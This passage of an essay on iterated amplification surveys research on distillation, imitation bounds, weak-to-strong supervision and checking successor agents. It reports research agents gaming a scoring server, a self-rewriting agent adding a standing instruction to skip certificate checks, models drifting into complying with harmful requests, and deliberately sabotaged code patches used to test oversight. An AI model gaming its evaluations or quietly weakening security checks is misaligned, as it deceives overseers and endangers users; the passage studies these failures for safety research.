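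Forward cross-entropy moves the student's action probabilities a fraction η of the way toward the teacher's, so the new probability of each action is p(a) + η(q(a) − p(a)). The student's return therefore rises by η times the gap between the teacher's return and its own, here 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. But the bad action also becomes more likely, because the teacher takes it more often than the student. If that action were dangerous, the student would become more dangerous even though its return is guaranteed to rise.

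### Tasks with more than one step

The proof for forward cross-entropy assumes that the student can represent the move toward the teacher and that the mix of situations it faces stays the same. The second assumption fails when the student's early choices determine which situations it faces later. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the return can then fall.

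In their counterexample, an agent first chooses a safe or a difficult route and then succeeds or fails. With one choice of numbers, the student takes the difficult route 10 percent of the time, succeeding on it 10 percent of the time and on the safe route 90 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 82 percent. The teacher takes the difficult route 90 percent of the time and succeeds 90 percent of the time on either. If the student moves a fraction w of the way toward the teacher in both decisions, its success rate is

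0.82 − 0.56w + 0.64w².

The agent starts choosing the difficult route before it can handle that route. Its success rate falls to about 70 percent when w is 0.44 and recovers to 82 percent only when w reaches 0.875. Developers who tested each successor and rejected any that did worse would stop at the first step, even though the agent at the end of the path is better than the one at the start.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose weighting each of the teacher's actions by its advantage for the *student*, meaning how well the student does if it takes that action and then continues on its own. They prove that a sufficiently small, idealized step of this kind never lowers the return. To test how often a teacher's advice helps in practice, they took 512 answers to mathematics problems, substituted the teacher's choice at the word or symbol where teacher and student disagreed most, and let the student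 finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6 percent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8 percent.

### How the objectives did in experiments

Agrawal and colleagues built DistIL on an older imitation method called DAgger, in which the student acts and an expert shows what it would have done in the situations the student reaches. DistIL uses forward cross-entropy in those situations. It also counts later disagreements with the teacher against the earlier choices that led to them. Existing self-distillation methods don't do this, and in a two-step example the omission leaves the student with a return of 1/3 instead of 2/5.

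Five hours of training on science questions raised the average score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 47.5 percent to 76.1 percent with DistIL, 73.0 percent with a reverse-KL method called SDPO, and 71.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. In another test, a smaller model was trained on 738 very hard mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect because the model never produced a correct answer to reward. DistIL raised the model's average on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.3 to 55.3 percent, while its average after SDPO was 49.6 percent.

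The comparisons don't isolate the choice of objective, because some of DistIL's lead comes from the part that passes disagreements back. DistIL did clearly worse when the researchers removed that part and kept the forward cross-entropy. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the updated model becomes both student and teacher after every round. The model started at an average of 19.5 percent on four mathematics competitions and ended at 66.0 percent with forward KL, 60.4 percent with reverse KL and 18.0 percent with Jensen-Shannon. Forward KL gives the same update as forward cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed, so its lead over reverse KL fits the theory. But reverse KL still produced a very large gain without any guarantee.

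The coding results are harder to trust. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the original tests of SDPO used the same programming problems for training and evaluation, holding back only some of the checks. DistIL's coding test likewise split the checks, using public ones for training and private ones for evaluation. When Adhinarta and colleagues held back whole problems, SDPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on them by 2.5 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7.

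### Sharpening what a model already knows

Yin and colleagues trained and tested their model with its separate reasoning stage switched off, and its score rose from 19.5 to 66.0 percent. The original model already scored 62.1 percent with that stage switched on, so much of the improvement may have come from making an existing ability easier to use.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, develop a theory of how a model can improve by training only on its own output, even though this gives it no new information about the world. They argue that improvement is possible because models are often better at judging a response than at producing one. *Sharpening* uses the model's judgment to pick out its best responses, then trains it to give those directly.

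In the simplest version, a response is scored by the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Perfect sharpening would make it answer correctly every time. But if a single wrong answer had a probability of 45 percent and the correct answer had 40, perfect sharpening would make the model wrong every time. The best score this method can reach is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

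Finding the favorite can also be expensive. Huang and colleagues define a *coverage coefficient*,

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the favorite response).

If the favorite has a probability of one half on half of the questions and one in a thousand on the rest, C is 501. For some classes of model, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the response. Methods that actively explore unusual responses can sometimes avoid this requirement, but only if the class of models has additional structure.

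An agent limited to the information it already has may still become much more capable. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a program that knows only the rules can in principle keep improving by computation alone. A model that recognizes valid proofs could likewise search for new ones. The limit matters much more when the agent needs to know what people want. If a model has never learned whether its user would object to some plan, sharpening cannot supply that information. In iterated amplification, that information has to come from the person.

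### Guarantees for imitation

An imitator's mistakes can grow quickly with the length of a task. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations that the demonstrator would reach. After one mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar and do badly for the rest of the task. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2.

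With ε = 0.1 percent, that is about 0.06 bad steps in a task of 10 steps and 5 in a task of 100.

DAgger reduces this because the learner also trains in the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it recovers from each mistake within u steps, the total number of bad steps is at most about εuT, or 0.5 when u is 5 and T is 100. The improvement disappears when mistakes are irreversible, because u is then as long as the rest of the task. Agrawal and colleagues prove a bound for DistIL that depends on a similar quantity, the largest loss from one arbitrary action if the teacher takes over afterwards.

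Plain imitation may be less fragile than the first formula implies. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the amount of data it needs can be independent of the task's length if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the demonstrator's policy is no harder to learn for longer tasks. This is because an imitator whose complete sequences of actions closely match the demonstrator's must earn nearly the same total reward, however many steps the task takes.

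All of these results assume that the learner can restart the task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen and colleagues, gives the first error bounds for an imitator in a world that never resets. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act and learns from the demonstrator's action. The requests become rarer as the models' predictions converge.

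Suppose the true model of the demonstrator is in the set. If the demonstrator would take some action with probability d, the imitator chooses it with probability at most d. The imitator also asks for help with probability θ, and the demonstrator then takes the action with probability d, so the total probability of the action is at most d(1 + θ). If the imitator asks with a probability of 10 percent at each of ten steps, and never again, any event is at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would then have a chance of less than three in a million.

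This guarantee is much better for safety because it applies to each event separately, so good results elsewhere can't offset a disaster. It also doesn't require anyone to write a reward function. But the imitator's initial set of models must include the true one, and the calculation would be far too large for realistic classes of model. The imitator also doesn't outperform its demonstrator, so all progress has to come from amplification. If ten successive agents each imitated the one before with the same factor of 2.6, the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster could reach 1.4 percent, even without the extra risk from combining many calls.

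### What the reward leaves out

The theorems about return guarantee safety only to the extent that the reward measures it. Laroche and colleagues use "safety" to mean protection against errors caused by limited data, and distinguish this from other meanings, such as whether people can interrupt an agent. If an agent learns to manipulate the person who assigns its rewards, its measured return rises, and the change would count as an improvement under all three methods of safe policy improvement.

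The average also covers only the tasks that developers measure. When Adhinarta and colleagues used SDPO to train a model on chemistry questions, its chemistry score rose from 41.3 to 77.7 percent, but its average score across three other sciences and software tool use fell by 16.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score to 68.9 percent and the average of the others by 1.6 points. A guarantee that the chemistry score won't fall would hold in both cases, even though SDPO made the model worse on the other tasks on average.

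Developers could try to include safety in the reward by attaching a large penalty to disasters. Suppose returns normally lie between 0 and 1, and a new policy gains 0.02 on ordinary work but causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks. The penalty must be more than 200 for the new policy to count as worse. But the amount of data required by the guarantee for baseline bootstrapping grows with the square of the largest possible return or loss, so raising that maximum from 1 to 200 multiplies the data needed by 40,000. The developers must also have thought of the disaster in advance to penalize it.

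## What has happened when such procedures were run?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five small problems involving permutations, tables and graphs. OpenAI called them toy tasks. Each can be solved directly with an algorithm, but the researchers proceeded as if they didn't know it.

In one task, the agent sees a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to one of those items, with no two sent to the same one. It must work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. A question about 12 applications splits into where the first 6 lead and where 6 more lead from there. Each of these splits into questions about 3, and so on down to a single application, which the overseer can look up. In another task, the agent adds up a function's values over every string of bits that fits a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark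 stands for either bit. This sum splits into two smaller ones, one with the first question mark replaced by 0 and the other with it replaced by 1.

A short program did the splitting in place of a human. Training consisted of four processes running side by side:

1. The program split up sample questions, got the agent's answers to the pieces and combined them.
2. A neural network learned to imitate the program's decisions.
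3. This network, with help from the agent, answered many more questions.
4. The agent trained on those questions and answers.

The agent never saw the correct answers, but it solved all five tasks about as well as a model trained directly on them. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, well above the 20 percent overhead that Christiano had hoped for. But amplification consulted the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers.

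The agent was always slightly less accurate than its amplified version. The amplified version needed several correct answers to questions one level easier, so it was slightly less accurate than the agent was at that easier level. The permutation task had five such levels, and at each one amplification gained more than distillation lost. A single agent trained continuously, so there were no separate generations. To keep training stable, the amplified version used an average of the agent's recent parameters, much like Christiano's suggestion of consulting an older version of the agent.

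These experiments provide evidence about whether the procedures make progress and how much computation they need. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the experiments do not show whether people can split up real work, because a program did the splitting. They also did not test safety, because an agent that finds distances in a graph can be wrong but has no user to manipulate and no reason to resist correction.

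### Weak teachers and strong students

If the overseer in IDA becomes less capable than the agent it trains, people may have to supervise an AI that surpasses them. *Weak-to-strong supervision* imitates this situation with two language models. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. They then train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct answers and use its score as the ceiling for the student's.

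*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success, the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

A student can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the example of a student that scores 60 percent on its own, learns from a teacher that scores 70 percent, and reaches 75 percent. If the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5. The paper explains that the two models have different knowledge, so the student can add the teacher's knowledge to its own.

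*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) also tried a short chain of models, each teaching a larger one. When a small model directly taught much larger ones to solve chess puzzles, accuracy leveled off as the students got larger. Accuracy kept rising when the chain included two models of intermediate size, for three rounds of teaching. The paper still concludes that simple chains won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

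In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*; summarized in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total. They shared their findings in a forum and sent each idea to a server that returned its PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

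The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was an early one that tested one idea with a simple scoring method. It also says the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

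That is a serious problem for safe scalability if developers need another search for each new model. The search may also be impossible when it matters most, which is when people supervise an AI on questions that nobody can answer. Each method had to train the student on the weak teacher's answers alone, but the server needed the correct answers to calculate a PGR, from which the agents could see after every attempt how close they were to the ceiling.

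Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was asked to have the model predict whether programs were correct, but it ran them against tests instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

Apart from the chess chain, these results cover a single round of teaching. They also measure only accuracy, so a student could recover the whole gap and still have aims that its teacher would not have noticed.

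### Automated work on ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues had similar agents try to make models safer. They chose ten failures, including deception, seeking power, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

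The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of 0. Using the geometric mean makes it much harder for a gain on one benchmark to hide a failure on another, although a benchmark's average can still hide losses in particular situations.

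For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they did not eliminate the failures. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap, so its models would still fall outside any S that required them never to be sycophantic.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their results, which suggests the agents didn't need those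 ideas.

The study gives weaker evidence that the new models were at least as good as the old. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but with their sample sizes, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass this check. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. One loss of this size may be tolerable, but such losses would quickly add up over several rounds.

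In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet could choose only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a set of simulated conversations covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus.

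This is the closest of these experiments to the induction step, in which a trusted agent helps align a more capable one. But it covers one round with a small gap in ability, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of test that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the new model could align a successor of its own, as Christiano's stronger notion of alignment requires.

The benchmarks also limit what the agents can fix. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish recognized failures to align the next agent from failures that occur because the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce the risk that a bad method will look good on a known failure, but they don't help with failures that have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that some harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. Progress on those could be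 slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. The resources needed to keep a model aligned would then grow relative to those needed to make it more capable.

### Measuring drift over twenty cycles

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model over up to 20 improvement cycles on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the system scored it against a reference solution and wrote a prompt asking for improvements. The paper treats the result of this prompt as the next model. The procedure it describes revises answers rather than retraining the model, so it resembles repeated amplification without distillation.

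The paper has three requirements for a stable system. The first is that the *goal drift index* should stay below a threshold. The index compares the current answer with the original model's:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of outputs + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

The researchers fitted the weights and the threshold, 0.44, to examples that people had labeled as drifting or not.

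The *constraint preservation score* is the fraction of stated rules that an answer obeys, such as using valid code or not making things up. It should stay at or near 1.

*Regression risk* is the estimated chance that quality will fall more than some margin δ below its best level so far, and it too should stay below a threshold. If Q is the best quality so far, q the quality predicted for the next cycle and σ the usual variation, the estimate is

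Φ((Q − δ − q) / σ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With Q = 0.80, δ = 0.05, q = 0.78 and σ = 0.03, the risk is about 16 percent.

The main results were:

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Goal drift index | Constraint preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 1.000 |
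| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 0.987 |

Quality improved least on truthfulness, the only area where rules were broken. More than half of the 170 violations consisted of made-up information.

Constraint preservation corresponds to membership in S in the per-round definition of safe scalability, but it covers only rules that someone has written down. Regression risk is a looser form of "at least as good as", because it allows some loss of quality. Strict improvement in every round would be hard to achieve. Sahoo and colleagues calculate that if each round independently has a 60 percent chance of raising quality, the chance of ten improvements in a row is 0.6 percent.

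The drift index has no counterpart in the definition. It compares every answer with the original model's, so a series of changes can't go unnoticed just because each one is small. But the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. Correcting a false statement changes its meaning, while inserting the word "not" into a safety instruction barely changes the vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that if the original model was misaligned, a low index means the model is still misaligned. The three requirements also don't include a condition for progress.

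I think the results are weak evidence that the safeguards work. The researchers ran no comparison without them, so drift might have stayed low anyway. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

### When safety wears away

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) retrained the model in every round, with much worse results. It used self-distillation, and the teacher's extra information was a short, harmless cue, such as a word of praise. After each update, the new model became the teacher for the next round.

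Two models with 14 billion parameters were trained on 20 harmful requests that the original models had all refused or answered safely, then tested on 440 other harmful requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with the test requests rose from 26 to 94 percent for one model and from 31 to 97 percent for the other. The first model needed four passes through the 20 requests (80 updates) and the second needed six (120 updates). Scores for mathematics and following instructions held up, so developers who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

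The cue didn't make the original models more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that it slightly changed the first few words of an answer, and that repetition amplified the change. If a model begins with its usual refusal 99 percent of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of any other opening by 1.05, the chance of another opening is still about 1 percent after one round but 57 percent after 100. If the original model remained the teacher throughout, the student would copy the same small shift each time. Compliance didn't rise when the researchers did this.

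The effect also grew with model size. In one family, the largest model (32 billion parameters) became 64 percentage points more compliant, while the smallest (0.6 billion) became slightly less compliant. For this procedure, better ingredients made safety worse, the opposite of what Evans's definition of safely scalable requires.

These figures are close to a worst case because the researchers reported the pass with the most misalignment, after excluding models whose output had broken down. Training on harmless requests caused the problem only when the requests were specially selected, not when they were chosen at random. The procedure had no human overseer and no helpers to add ability, so it wasn't IDA. Still, the result is direct evidence against assuming that a safe model trained on its own safe answers will have safe successors.

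Researchers have also tried to improve safety from round to round. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes ReSI, a method that creates several candidates and keeps the one with the largest gain in safety. A candidate is eligible only if it still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions well enough compared with the *initial* model, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. The experiments covered four models, each with one to three accepted rounds. They provide useful evidence about preserving safety and ability together, but they don't extend to the 80 updates after which one of the self-distilled models had almost stopped refusing.

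Gong and colleagues caution that many well-known safety failures don't establish drift, because the experiments didn't track those failures across successive updates. Finding the same flaw in several successors doesn't establish drift either, since a common source might have introduced it into each one separately.

The survey reports one experiment that traced a flaw through later versions. It used Hyperagents, a system where one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of making improvements. The experimenters planted tasks involving websites with security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The rewriting agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they hadn't seen before. They kept doing so even after the experimenters removed the planted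 tasks and ran further rounds of improvement.

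## Can a stronger agent be checked before it is trusted?

The per-round definition requires a safe agent to have a safe successor. Developers can use that guarantee only if they, or the agent they already trust, can check whether a particular successor is safe. A proof of the successor's safety would be the surest check.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff imagine an agent that acts only on proof. It has a goal G and a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G. The agent is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't predict everything the successor will do, since it would then hardly need a successor. It has to approve the rule itself, with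 an argument like this:

1. The successor takes b only if T proves that b leads to G.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b really does lead to G.
3. So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The agent can establish the first step from the successor's design. The argument fails at the second step, which assumes that T is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T must already prove φ. A system that could prove its own soundness would therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. T can guarantee the successor's conclusions only where it already proves them, so the agent would have to do the successor's work in advance.

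The agent could still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be some system T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. Later agents may be faster and better informed, but each can prove less than the one before, and the number of rounds is fixed at the start.

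Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways around the obstacle, but consider the problem only partly solved. One method uses a single system that includes an unspecified whole number κ. If κ is above zero, the system can trust anything that the same system proves, with κ − 1 in place of κ in the conclusion. Every agent can use the same system because κ, which measures how much trust is left, never gets a specific value. But the system can't prove that κ is above zero, so its approval always depends on that assumption.

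Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs. It provably comes to trust its own later estimates. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so it can't be used to decide whether to trust the successor built in a particular round, such as the sixth.

A simple remedy is to make the successor hand over a proof for every action. The agent checks each proof line by line and ends up with its own proof that b leads to G, without assuming that T is sound. However, the successor can then take only actions that it can prove are good, and nobody has a formal statement of what users want. In IDA, the person and her helpers judge a successor on evidence rather than proofs, so the obstacle rules out one way to be certain about a successor but doesn't block the procedure.

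### An impossibility theorem about all programs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a much broader conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper treats an AI system as a computer program and a safety property P as a set of functions from inputs to outputs. A program is safe if the function it computes is in P. The main theorem is that no algorithm for certifying the safety of very general AI systems can meet three conditions at once: it never certifies an unsafe system, it never misses a safe one, and it finishes in a practical amount of time.

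Much of this follows from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M until it stops, ignores the result and then behaves like a safe assistant. If M never stops, the second program never answers anything, which we assume P doesn't count as safe. The second program is therefore safe exactly when M stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program is safe could then also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

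Limiting the system to finite hardware helps only partly. A checker could in principle try every possibility on one finite machine, but there may be far too many. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on every possible finite machine.

For self-modification, the paper defines a *transition operator* Φ, which turns each program into its successor. Suppose Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and suppose the program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, to the property of keeping the same safety status under Φ.

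Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next change, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change Φ makes every program give no answer on inputs other than 0. The successor is always unsafe, so its status is trivial to predict, and the hard part is telling whether the current program is safe.

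The conclusion does hold for some other operators. Suppose the successor gives no answers until it finds an input to which the old program answers 1. To predict whether the successor will ever answer, we must determine whether such an input exists. No algorithm can do this for every old program, even if we know that the old program always answers.

The paper's advice about certificates is sound in either case. The property P must stay fixed, because if it changed with the system, any system could pass. The certificate must be redone after every change, because the existing one describes the old program. If the new version starts work before the check is finished, it runs uncertified until then. Developers using IDA can avoid this by keeping A[n+1] out of use until the check is complete, though this causes some delay.

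### Weaker supervisors and stronger ones

The paper includes iterated amplification among the approaches that its argument rules out. A supervisor weaker than the agent can examine only part of the agent's behavior. If it tests a fixed list of a million inputs, some possible successor behaves perfectly on all of them and badly on another. Longer lists don't solve the problem, because for any fixed schedule of tests there is a sequence of unsafe agents, each of which passes every test in its round. Gumbau Mezquita says that a supervisor strong enough to understand everything the agent might do would itself be a general, self-modifying AI. That supervisor would need to be checked, and so would whoever checked it.

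The evasive agents in this dilemma are constructed from a known list of tests, but developers can use random, secret tests instead. An agent that misbehaves on one input in a thousand would then have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 tests. An agent that misbehaves on one input in a billion would still almost certainly pass, so the gap between average-case and worst-case guarantees remains.

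The weak supervisor in the proof also sees only inputs and outputs. A supervisor that can read the program may be able to settle infinitely many cases at once. For example, anyone who reads a program that returns x + x can tell, without running it, that the result is even for every whole number x. A supervisor also doesn't have to modify itself, as the version of IDA with separate agents shows.

A theorem about all programs doesn't rule out checking a program designed to be checkable. Many compilers reject any program that they can't show to be free of certain errors, so they reject some good programs but never have to solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem can be avoided in this way. Developers can restrict self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, or demand a proof with every action, if they are willing to give up some ability or speed. A procedure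 that runs in rounds can use a check that rejects many safe successors, as long as the check accepts enough of them.

Current AI systems are hard to check mainly because nobody designed them to be checked. A language model that reads a limited amount of text is a finite object, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and symbols, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of length ten, too many to check one by one. Developers also lack a formal definition of S, which a proof would need. Both difficulties would remain even if the impossibility theorem were false.

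### A new safety case for each agent

Engineers usually have no complete proof that a system is safe. Six industries in Britain use a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. The developers describe the whole system, including the people who monitor it, and specify where and for how long it will run. They list the catastrophes it might cause and argue that their total probability is below some threshold, such as 0.1 percent. An outside evaluator then assesses the argument, ideally alongside an opposing "risk case". Running the system for longer than planned requires a reassessment.

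A procedure with many rounds can be extended in the same way, one stage at a time, with a new safety case for each successor. Since the risks add up, a limit of 0.1 percent on the total risk over ten rounds leaves about 0.01 percent for each round.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which they expect developers to rely on in this order as AI becomes more powerful:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
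- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the restrictions and monitoring in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisors judge that it is safe.

Developers therefore can't just repeat the previous round's argument with new numbers. Suppose the first three agents are safe because none of them could carry out a serious cyberattack. If the fourth could, its developers have to show that their monitoring would stop it. If the sixth could get past the monitoring, they have to show that it wouldn't try. Clymer and colleagues think it will probably take fundamental research advances to rule out that an agent is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Developers who want to defer to AI advisors about the next agent have to solve that problem first, because the advisors' opinion is worth little unless the advisors are trustworthy.

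The safety case also has to cover the method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that earlier checks may no longer be valid if a round of improvement changes how later agents are trained or evaluated. None of the sixteen example arguments in *Safety Cases* gets full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI. Developers can use a safety case to organize their reasoning about each successor, but they have to get the evidence separately.

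### Adjusting caution as failures come in

Another approach accepts that some failures will happen and controls how often. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider a strong agent that proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences. One of the options is always a safe *baseline*, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score every option. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

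agent's score − λ · Δ.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the agent scores an action 0.7 higher than the baseline, and the action has a penalty of 2. The system prefers the action to the baseline only if λ is below 0.35.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the failure rate that developers will accept and η is the step size. A failure makes the system more cautious, and a safe action makes it slightly less so. Let L be the level of λ at which the system always chooses the baseline, and λ₀ the starting value. After T actions, the guarantee is

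average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

In the proof, the final value of λ is λ₀ plus η times the amount by which the total loss exceeds αT. This value can never be much above L, because once λ exceeds L, the system chooses only the baseline and has no more losses. This limits how far the total loss can exceed αT.

With α = 5 percent, L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the bound is 16 percent after 100 actions and 5.1 percent after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. But it assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the baseline never causes a loss, that every other action has some penalty, and that the system sees the true loss after each action.

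To test the method, Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, they told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the patches, each seeing only four other files from the project. The simplest patch, which was never sabotaged, was the baseline.

| Setting | Sabotaged patches used | Problems solved |
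|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate stayed close to the target, but at the 5 percent target, the system kept less than a seventh of the improvement that the strong agent could offer over the baseline. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, a 15 percent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

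In a procedure with rounds, the trusted base agent's action could serve as the baseline and the successor's as the alternative, but the loss would be difficult to observe. The experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged and gave the system this information. If developers noticed only one sabotaged patch in five, the system would treat the rest as safe and become less strict, holding the *observed* rate at 5 percent while the true rate was 25 percent. The guarantee is also an average, so a target of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 failures in a million actions. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

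### Can today's models judge safety research?

To check their successors, agents need good judgment about questions that have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one kind of judgment, whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. A language model wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

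The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. There were so few pairs that nearly every model scored within two standard deviations of the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the best models at general agent work scored near chance. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions.

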